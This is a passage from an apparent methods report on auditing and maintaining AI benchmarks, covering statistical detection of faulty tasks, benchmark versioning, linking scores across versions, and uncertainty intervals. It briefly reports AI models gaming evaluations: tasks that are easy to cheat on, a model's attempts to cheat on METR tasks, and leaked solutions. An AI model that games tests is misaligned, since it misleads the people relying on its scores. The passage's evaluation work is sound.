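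Successful runs can also expose problems that auditors would miss if they read only failures. If a model passes a task without changing the part of the program that contains the bug, the tests are probably too weak. A pass on a task that should be impossible, like those GPT-5.2 solved in SWE-bench Verified, suggests that the model has seen the solution.

The team has already checked that the code passed every test before anyone planted the faults. This check catches broken environments and tests that nothing can pass, but it can't show that the tests accept other valid repairs. The original pylint fix passed the pylint tests because the same developer wrote both, and the mistaken "is not one of" operator passed its mistaken test for the same reason. OpenAI says programmers write tests like these to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

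A second solution, written by someone who has seen only the instructions, is a much better check. If it fails, either the solver made a mistake or the task is unfair, and a short conversation is usually enough to tell which. Collecting human baselines involves the same work, so a team already paying for baselines has little extra to pay for beyond investigating the failures. Trying only one task from each program would find faults in the shared programs but miss many in individual tests.

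Model attempts are a cheaper source of alternative solutions because the team already pays for them. An engineer who reads a rejected repair often finds a reasonable interpretation of the instruction that the task's author didn't consider. This may be one reason the later audit of SWE-bench Verified caught faults that the three original reviewers had let through.

### Statistical signs of a bad task

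Auditors can't read every log in a battery with thousands of questions, so they need a way to choose which questions to check. A question may be faulty if strong models fail it and weak models pass it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method and tests it on nine benchmarks.

They started from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its total score. Suppose the total contains everything the results can reveal about a model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that the results must then follow the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory in which every question separates strong and weak models equally sharply. The chance of a right answer, p, then rises with ability on every question. Now take two questions, j and k, and let X be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model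 of known ability, success on one question gives no further information about success on the other. Across many models, the results are therefore related only because some models are more able than others:

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ, pₖ) ≥ 0

The covariance can't be negative because both chances rise with ability. By the same reasoning, each question's results should correlate positively with the total score. If a question's measured correlations are negative, the assumption that the chances rise with ability may be wrong, or the question may be faulty.

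Suppose ten models have attempted the example battery. Only one of the five highest-scoring models passes the invoicing task, while four of the five lowest-scoring models pass it. The correlation between passing the task and being in the top half is −0.6. Perhaps the tests mishandle partial refunds and fail the stronger models for handling them correctly. But with only ten models, a task whose results were unrelated to ability would show a correlation this low or lower about 10% of the time, so the team should read the task rather than delete it on this evidence alone.

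Truong and colleagues used three related statistics to flag faulty questions. The first is a question's correlation with the total score. The second is its average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, which treats each pass or fail as the result of a continuous underlying skill and estimates how closely those skills are related. The third compares a question's total covariance with the amount expected by chance. The researchers tried all three on GSM8K, where an earlier revision had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. Each statistic found these questions faster than simpler methods, such as looking for questions on which models disagreed most. But the three flagged partly different questions, and none found all 88.

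Experts then reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations in each of the nine benchmarks. On the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. A random 50 from GSM8K would contain about four or five of the questions labelled faulty. The 84% is for one benchmark, and it doesn't measure what share of all faults the method finds or how common faults are in the remaining questions.

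The faults varied, and some explain why better models did worse. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks for an insulting story about a woman, using the slang word "bird" for her. Models that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the slang. In GSM8K, the automatic grader rejected "$7.00" when the reference was "$7", although the question gave prices to two decimal places. The reviewers also found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier revision had missed, partly because it did not cover grading problems.

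A few faulty tasks can greatly change models' rankings when most models score close to the maximum. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second afterwards.

The method needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. For a public benchmark with published results, the calculation takes about a minute on 1,000 questions. But running 60 models on the example battery would cost $48,000, so designers of a new battery have to use other methods until enough results accumulate.

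The statistics also can't detect a faulty task that every model fails, because a correlation requires variation in the scores. This may happen when a test requires a function name that models can't guess. A sound task can also look faulty if the battery measures several abilities. For example, an invoicing task that depends mainly on accounting might favour models that are otherwise weak at repairing software.

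### Using models as reviewers

A language model can read every task, which is usually impractical for people. In a smaller experiment, Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions in GSM8K, along with the reference answers and several models' responses. o1 classified each question as valid or invalid and gave a short reason, so that a person only had to check the reason. About 30 questions were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, meaning that almost all the questions it called invalid really were.

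That result comes from school mathematics, which was easy for o1. A model that can't solve a task is less useful for checking it, since it may accept a wrong reference answer or reject a right one. It can still detect that a description refers to a missing diagram, or that a test checks something the description doesn't mention.

The SWE-bench Pro audit suggests that models are also too lenient about weak tests, since engineers named these as the main fault more than twice as often as models did. To notice a weak test, a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass, which is harder than finding the cause of an error message. The team could ask models to write a repair that passes the tests without fixing the bug. If the repair passes and an engineer confirms that it is wrong, this shows that the tests are too weak without relying on the model's opinion.

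An audit can favour one developer's models even if every fault it finds is real. Suppose a team examines only the tasks that model A failed, and corrects ten tests that had rejected its valid repairs. A's score rises by five points. Model B may have lost as many points to other faults, but nobody examined the tasks it failed. OpenAI selected tasks for its SWE-bench Verified audit from its own model's failures. This did little harm because OpenAI used the audit as grounds for abandoning the battery. But a team that plans to keep and correct a battery should select tasks from the failures of several developers' models.

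### Error reports from users

People who use a battery find faults that its builders miss, because each user studies the runs of a different model. Their reports help only if someone acts on them. One person who said they had audited all of SWE-bench Pro estimated that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable, because the tasks were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. They had reported the problem to the project and received no reply.

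Private tasks get fewer error reports. Outsiders can read only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so Epoch AI has to find errors in the other 326 itself or pay people to look for them. If the example team publishes four of its 40 programs, users can find faults in the 20 tasks that come from those programs. The private tasks may have similar faults, such as a careless way of comparing amounts of money, so the team should check them whenever users find a fault in the public ones.

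A report of a faulty task should identify the task and version, include the submission that the grader misjudged, and explain why the verdict was wrong. With this information, an engineer can confirm the fault in minutes. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how many faults exist, because people report tasks that their model unfairly fails much more readily than tasks that it unfairly passes.

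### When experts disagree about the answer

Some reference answers are plainly wrong. Two medical professionals who reviewed questions for Truong and colleagues found an MMLU question whose reference answer is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises. Other MMLU questions refer to a photograph or chart that isn't there. Some were adapted from exam questions with five options, and whoever cut them to four removed the correct one. In ThaiExam, the software that converted scanned pages into text misread the Thai numeral seven as three, so the correct answer to a question about counting nouns was missing from the options.

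Disputed answers are harder to deal with. Some clinical questions in MMLU ask for the "second most common" cause of something, which depends on the country, the hospital and the year. MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams, has questions with treatment options so similar that experts would have to debate which is best. Marking the reference answer as either right or wrong would be misleading in these cases.

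Auditors can separate these cases by having two or more experts answer the question before they see the reference answer. If the experts agree and can cite evidence against the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If they disagree, the question is disputed, and the team can accept more than one answer or exclude the question from the score. But doctors often have to decide without a consensus, so a battery that excludes every disputed question would barely test a model's judgement in such cases.

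Builders who write their own tasks can usually prevent disputes over the correct answer. Two accountants might disagree about how to round the tax on a partial refund, but the example team can put the rounding rule in the instruction. Customers rarely specify such things, so the task becomes slightly less realistic, but the verdict is much easier to defend.

### Estimating how many faults remain

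A team can estimate how many faults an audit missed by using two independent reviewers. Suppose two engineers each read all 200 tasks in the example battery, which costs $10,000 at 15 minutes a task. The first finds 20 faulty tasks and the second finds 24, with 16 tasks on both lists.

The second engineer found 16 of the first engineer's 20, or 80%. If that engineer is equally good at finding the others, then the 24 tasks are 80% of all the faulty ones, and the total is

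20 × 24 / 16 = 30

Together the engineers found 20 + 24 − 16 = 28 different faulty tasks, so about two remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The formula assumes that the engineers work separately and that every fault is equally easy to find. The second assumption is rarely true. Suppose 12 of the faults were so obvious that both engineers were certain to find them. Of the less obvious faults, the first engineer found eight and the second found 12, including four that both found. Applied only to these, the formula gives 8 × 12 / 4 = 24. Adding the 12 obvious faults gives a total of 36, so eight faulty tasks remain unfound instead of two, although the engineers' lists are the same.

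Shared blind spots cause a larger error. If neither engineer knows the accounting rules for refunds, both will overlook every fault that depends on those rules, and no calculation from their lists can reveal the omission. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro shared a blind spot by design, since both covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. Even perfect agreement between them would provide no information about the other 445 tasks.

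False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If four of the tasks that only the second engineer listed were sound, the correct calculation would be 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, not 30. The team should therefore confirm each fault before counting it.

The estimate is more trustworthy if the reviewers work in different ways, such as when one reads the descriptions and tests while the other studies failed and successful runs. The team can also pay someone with different expertise to check a random sample of the tasks that both reviewers passed. Checking 50 of these 172 tasks would cost $1,250. If eight of the 172 were faulty and the new reviewer could recognise them all, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only about 6%. For SWE-bench Pro, if engineers had checked a random 50 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found nothing wrong, OpenAI could have been fairly confident that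 fewer than 6% of the 445, or about 26 tasks, were broken.

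## How can a battery be changed without losing comparison with earlier scores?

A team that finds faulty tasks should fix them, but each fix changes what the score means. Suppose users discover, a year after release, that the tests for ten of the example battery's 200 tasks reject every correct solution. The team fixes all ten, and a new model then scores 66%. The first model scored 60% on the original battery, where it could not pass those ten tasks, so some of the six-point difference may come from the fixes rather than from a more capable model.

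Six of the ten tasks needed only better tests. The team kept the first model's repairs, so it regrades those six, and four pass. The other four tasks also needed clearer instructions, so the team pays $16 to run the first model on them again, and the model passes three. The first model's score on the corrected battery is 127 out of 200, or 63.5%, and the new model's lead shrinks to 2.5 points.

If the developer had withdrawn the first model, the team could still have compared the two models fairly by leaving out the four tasks with new instructions. The first model passed 124 of the remaining 196, or 63.3%.

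### Matching the remedy to the change

Software developers often use three-part version numbers, and a team can number its battery the same way to show readers how each change affects comparison with earlier scores.

| Change | Example | Old scores | Next version after 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader or calculation corrected | A test mishandles partial refunds | Rescore the stored outputs | 1.0.1 |
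| Some tasks corrected or removed | An instruction leaves out a rounding rule | Rerun the corrected tasks and drop the removed ones | 1.1.0 |
| Design changed | Longer programs, or a different mix of faults | Start a new series, and link it to the old one if possible | 2.0.0 |

A new scaffold or a larger budget belongs in the last row even if the tasks stay the same, because either can change scores more than a typical repair does.

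Developers number their versions differently, so a version number alone is a poor guide to how much a battery has changed. METR added 73 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, while Epoch AI only corrected and removed problems in v2 of FrontierMath.

A public change log should therefore accompany the number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who adjust a protocol to record what they changed, why, and how it affected results. Users of a revised battery need the same three facts. An entry might read: "Task 117: tests now accept refunds rounded to the nearest cent. Regraded 22 models; nine gained a pass and none lost one." For private tasks, the team can use code numbers that reveal nothing about the content.

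Saved outputs can be rescored with a new grader only if the model would have produced the same output under that grader. This is usually true, but tasks that let the model submit several times and learn whether each answer was right need new runs, because a mistake by the old grader would have changed what the model tried next.

When a task changes, the team should rerun every model on it, including those that passed before. If it reran only the failures, scores could go up but never down. Rerunning 22 models on four changed tasks costs $352, compared with $17,600 for rerunning them on the whole battery. The harder problem is that developers withdraw old models. METR tested two models on its new tasks with its old software because they were about to be withdrawn.

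### Linking two versions with anchor tasks

Even a redesigned battery usually keeps some tasks unchanged. These anchor tasks can link scores on the two versions when nobody can run the old models any more. Suppose version 2 of the example battery keeps 100 tasks and replaces the other 100. An old model that attempted only version 1 and a new model that attempted only version 2 still have those 100 tasks in common.

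| | 100 anchor tasks | Other 100 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, version 1 | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| New model, version 2 | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The totals are equal, but the new model scored 15 points higher on the tasks both models attempted. The replacement tasks therefore appear harder than the ones they replaced.

To estimate what the old model would have scored on version 2, the team can convert each pass rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On the anchors, the old model's 55% becomes 0.20 and the new model's 70% becomes 0.85, a gap of 0.65. On the replacement tasks, the new model's 50% becomes zero. If the gap is the same on these tasks, the old model's log-odds would be −0.65, which is a pass rate of 34%. Its total on version 2 would be about 45%, or 15 points below the new model's.

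This estimate is rough. With 100 anchors, the 15-point gap has a standard error of almost seven points if all the results are independent, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The anchors should also resemble the rest of the battery. If they were all date errors, a model that had improved only at dates would seem to have improved across the whole battery.

The method fails if the anchors have leaked. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one and would have passed 55% of the anchors, but it has memorised solutions to a third of those it would have failed. That raises its score on the anchors to 70%. Both models would pass 50% of the replacement tasks. All the figures in the table are the same as before, but the old model would have scored 52.5% on version 2 instead of 45%. Anyone using the link would therefore infer a large improvement where there was none,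 and could not detect the mistake from the table.

Comparing scores on private and published anchors can reveal a leak, but a gap between them doesn't prove one. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks in its suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine learning research problems. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised those problems. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

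### FrontierMath v2

Epoch AI had to produce new scores to compare the corrected FrontierMath (v2) with the original (v1). It reported that rankings were similar and scores were higher on v2, and it kept the v1 results on a separate page. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's repost of Epoch AI's announcements, Epoch AI first added scores for selected notable models, including recent Claude Opus models, and planned to add others soon after. A model without a v2 score can be compared with other models only on v1.

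The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of corrected and removed problems but doesn't separate wrong reference answers from wrong wording. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 135 corrected problems Epoch AI could have rescored using models' old answers.

### METR's time horizons

METR changed its tasks, its software and its statistics within five weeks. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) on 29 January. For this version, METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, usually because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect.

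METR re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models scored under the original version (TH1). Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a very different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows part of the result.

| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
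| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The early models' horizons fell and the recent ones' rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations.

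METR ran three models on the new suite with both systems to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. The horizons were almost identical, for example 116 minutes for o3 with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. This check is worth copying whenever a team has to change two things at once.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve it uses to turn pass rates into a horizon. The curve puts the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t at

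p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old calculation penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall from there to 50%. If a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours when β is 1 but only four hours when β is 2. The real correction was much smaller and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR needed no new runs for it, but it kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so two sets of values now share that name.

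Readers can compare two TH1 values, or two TH1.1 values calculated after the correction. Mixing versions can be seriously misleading. Dividing Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon by GPT-5's TH1 horizon gives 2.3, but dividing it by GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon gives 1.5. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows the two versions as separate series, but in August 2026 its list of common questions still gave GPT-5's old value of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The values in the January announcement predate the correction, so the 320 minutes it gave for Opus 4.5 shouldn't be compared with the 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6.

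Time horizons should stay comparable across a change of tasks better than percentage scores do, because a two-hour task takes a person two hours in any suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure partly because ordinary benchmarks can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. But difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

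### Joining different benchmarks

Versions can also be linked through models that have attempted both, and the same idea works for entirely different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a form of item response theory in which each benchmark plays the part of a single task:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α has the same role as it does for a single task.

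Suppose α is 1 for both an old benchmark and a new one. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark and model B scores 88%, so B's capability is two units higher. B scores 27% on the new benchmark and model C scores 73%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although they have no benchmark in common. The formula predicts that A would score about 5% on the new benchmark and C about 98% on the old one. In practice α is unknown and differs between benchmarks, so linking two benchmarks requires scores on both from at least two models of different ability, and preferably from many more.

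This calculation assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability on every benchmark. If B's developer had trained it heavily for the old benchmark, B and C would both look further ahead of A than they are, even though C never attempted that benchmark. The calculation also assumes that evaluators elicited B's ability equally well both times. With many shared models, unrelated errors partly cancel out, but a habit common to all developers, such as training mainly on coding and mathematics, affects the whole scale.

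New results can also change earlier scores. Epoch AI put o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its table and at 142.7 in a later one, although the model had not changed. Anyone who plots the index should take all the values from one edition.

Some forecasters use index scores to estimate METR horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. This adds the assumption that a relationship observed in earlier, less capable models still holds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these estimates greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. His criticism also applies to METR's measured horizons if people read them as descriptions of ordinary work.

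### When to retire a battery

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5% on the original 50 problems, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 scores normally use only the 41 private problems, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 solved, and a better model could solve only one more.

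The two scores come from different versions, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. The leading model of July 2025 scored 5%, which meant two or three solved problems. Even if it would also have solved all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have scored less than 40% on the new version. Leakage is a possible concern, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 88% in June.

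METR's suite lost its usefulness more gradually. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the new version "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. By September, METR (2026) was using five selected tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities.

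METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them. Both the tasks and the graders have changed, which makes the update closer to a new battery than a repair. Readers should therefore check how METR treated older models before adding new values to the old curve.

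Leakage is a reason to retire a battery once the team can no longer estimate its effect. Faults are a reason when they could explain the score differences that users care about, as with the top scores on SWE-bench Verified. A high fault rate doesn't always make retirement necessary, since FrontierMath's rankings changed little after its corrections. But when users need to measure very high reliability, even a few faults can be enough reason to retire a battery. METR (2026) notes that if broken tasks capped scores at 98%, every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero.

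The team should prepare a new battery before the old one saturates. Models that score 30–70% on both batteries provide a good link between the two sets of scores. If the team waits until the leading models score 98% on the old battery, it will be hard to tell from those scores how far apart the models are. A saturated battery can still be useful for comparing cheaper models or checking that an update hasn't made a model worse.

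### Frozen or renewed?

If a battery is frozen, evaluators can compare a new model's score directly with scores from years earlier, without paying for new tasks or relying on a statistical link between versions. However, its tasks leak, its known faults remain, and the best scores approach the maximum.

Regular updates keep a battery fresh, but they can also change the rankings of models that haven't changed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released GDPx in November 2026 to test agents on long professional tasks, and plans to update it every three to six months, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The best model completed 12% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked third overall but first when SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters had held it back. An update that gave those fields less weight could therefore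 change which model ranks first.

Gradual replacement is a compromise. If the example team replaced its ten oldest programs every year, each version would share 150 tasks with the one before. After four years, none of the original tasks would remain, and the first and latest versions would be connected only through a chain of four yearly links. If the links had independent errors, each with a standard error of three points, the standard error of the whole chain would be six points.

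The team could instead keep ten private programs permanently and renew the other 30. Running a model on the permanent 50 tasks costs only $200, and the team can compare those scores directly, without the chain. But 50 tasks are enough to detect only large changes, and they will eventually leak or become too easy.

The firm choosing between two models doesn't need this history and should run both on the newest version. An observer tracking a trend over several years needs the permanent tasks, or good links between versions, much more than fresh questions.

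When a battery changes, any safety threshold based on it needs to be converted separately. The repairs at the start of this section raised the first model's score from 60% to 63.5%, closer to the 65% threshold, though the model was no more dangerous. If the developer chose 65% because an earlier model with that score had helped people cause harm in other tests, the team should rescore that model on the corrected battery and use its new score as the threshold. The developer should commit to this rule before testing the next model, so that it can't pick whichever version keeps the model below the threshold.

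## How should uncertainty about correctness be reported?

The model scored 60% on the example battery, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67% if the tasks are independent. That interval covers only chance variation in which tasks the team wrote and which ones the model passed on this run. Uncertainty about correctness is the separate possibility that the score is wrong because some tasks are faulty or the tests misjudged some repairs. The score also depends on scoring conventions, such as whether a run that exhausts its budget counts as a failure.

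Evaluators should report these three sources separately because each has to be handled differently. Adding tasks reduces only the effect of chance, while reducing doubts about correctness takes audits and better graders. When the result depends on a convention, the evaluator has to choose one and show what the result would have been under the others.

Many evaluators don't even report how much their results could vary by chance. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of whether hiring software treats applicants fairly and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

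### Chance: which tasks and which runs

The right interval depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) shows that the choice of tasks adds uncertainty only to estimates of generalised accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of tasks, therefore suits generalised accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

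Suppose two models each attempt the example battery's 200 tasks five times, and one scores five points higher. With the variances assumed earlier for the cost calculation, each score has a standard error of 0.9 points as a measure of benchmark accuracy and 3.0 points as a measure of generalised accuracy. Chance variation between attempts can't plausibly explain the lead, but the lead might reverse on a different 200 tasks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a notice summarising AI 800-3, some pairs of models in real results may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

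Keller and colleagues also recommend a less familiar method, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that a model passes a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The method treats task difficulties as draws from a bell curve and uses all the runs to estimate θ and the curve's width. It then averages p over the whole curve, including difficulties that no task in the battery has, to get the generalised accuracy.

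In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite), the method's estimates of generalised accuracy were close to plain averages, but its intervals were narrower. They were narrower because the method makes additional assumptions, such as the shape of the curve. Evaluators should state all of these assumptions and can check some of them against the data.

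The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across runs of each table question, but their success varied more between table questions. Repeated runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and new questions would help more with the tables.

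Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero, which some evaluators do to remove variation between runs. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answer. Averaging over repeated runs can bring the total close to 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of being correct on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs cannot reduce it.

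### Tasks that come in groups

The example battery has five faults in each of 40 programs. Let v be the variance of a single result, m the number of tasks in a program, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same program. The sum of the m results has a variance of mv + m(m − 1)ρv, and dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(v/m)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent tasks would give a variance of v/m, so grouping multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 3.5 points to 5.1, and the 95% interval becomes 50% to 70%. The 200 tasks then give about as much information as 91 tasks from separate programs.

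A correlation of 0.3 lies between the estimates for two real batteries in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). GSM-Symbolic makes many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The correlation was about 0.74 between versions from the same template, but only 0.037 between tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified. In the example battery, these values would give standard errors of 6.9 and 3.7 points. Five faults in one small program are probably less alike than versions of one sum and more alike than bugs from different parts of a large project, so 0.3 is plausible. The team should still replace it with an estimate from its own results.

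Ignoring groups of related problems can make a confidence interval far too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from only ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the score on the full pool 51% of the time.

Miller gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of ρ:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of tasks, x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and x̄ is the overall score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same group. Pairs with matching results increase the sum, and pairs with different results decrease it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only about 10%. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups beside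 the number of questions, so that readers can see how much of the evidence is independent.

The formula needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole groups, on 40 SWE-bench tasks from just two projects, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 53% of the time. Two projects provide very little information about how much projects differ. Using the correlation from earlier systems' public results raised this coverage to about 94%. The example team has 40 programs, so it can rely on its own data.

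### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Suppose the example model passes 120 tasks and a second model passes 135. Both pass 105, only the first passes another 15, only the second passes another 30, and both fail the remaining 50.

| Method | Lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the scores as separate | 7.5 points | 4.8 points | −1.9 to 16.9 |
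| Compare task by task | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | 1.0 to 14.0 |

The paired comparison is more precise because tasks that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. Only the 45 tasks on which the models differ affect the comparison. The gain in precision depends on the correlation between the models' results, which is 0.52 here. Miller recommends reporting that correlation along with the difference and its interval.

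Grouping matters less here than it does for a single score, because difficulty that a program poses for both models also cancels out. But if the differences within a program had a correlation of even 0.1, the interval would still widen to about −0.2 to 15.2. The evidence for the second model would remain fairly good, and the firm would lose little by acting on it, but the team couldn't claim that the result passed the usual significance test.

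### Small batteries

Miller's intervals use the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In its simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller batteries.

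The failure is obvious if the example model passes all 25 date tasks. The usual standard error is then √(1 × 0 / 25), or zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 25 passes can't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 87% to 100%. A simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same interval.

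For all 200 tasks, the choice of interval hardly matters, since the Wilson interval is 53.1% to 66.5% and the usual interval is 53.2% to 66.8%. Grouping has a much larger effect, and the Wilson interval doesn't account for it. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals of the right width. The example team could use such a model for the whole battery, and Wilson intervals for a kind of fault whose 25 tasks all come from different programs.

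### Adding the grader's errors

The tests accept 92% of right repairs and 6% of wrong ones, and correcting for these errors turned the observed 60% into an estimate of 63%. The correction also adds uncertainty. It divides by 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86, which stretches any error in the observed score. And the team estimated both rates, s and f, from only 100 repairs each, so they have standard errors of their own, of 2.7 and 2.4 points. For small errors, the variance of the corrected estimate p is approximately

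(SE(q)² + p² SE(s)² + (1 − p)² SE(f)²) / (s − f)²

where q is the observed pass rate. With 5.1 points for q, this gives a standard error of 6.4 points.

| What the interval allows for | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with independent tasks | 60% | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| Chance, with grouped tasks | 60% | 5.1 points | 50% to 70% |
| Grouped tasks and measured grader error | 63% | 6.4 points | 50% to 75% |

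The full result is therefore 63%, give or take about 12.5 points, nearly twice the margin that the simplest formula gave. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 programs, so even if engineers graded all 200 repairs perfectly, the margin would still be about ten points.

Using a language model as the grader would add another source of error, because a different model or prompt might give different verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this error for 141 responses to safety prompts, graded by three models. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In this application and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

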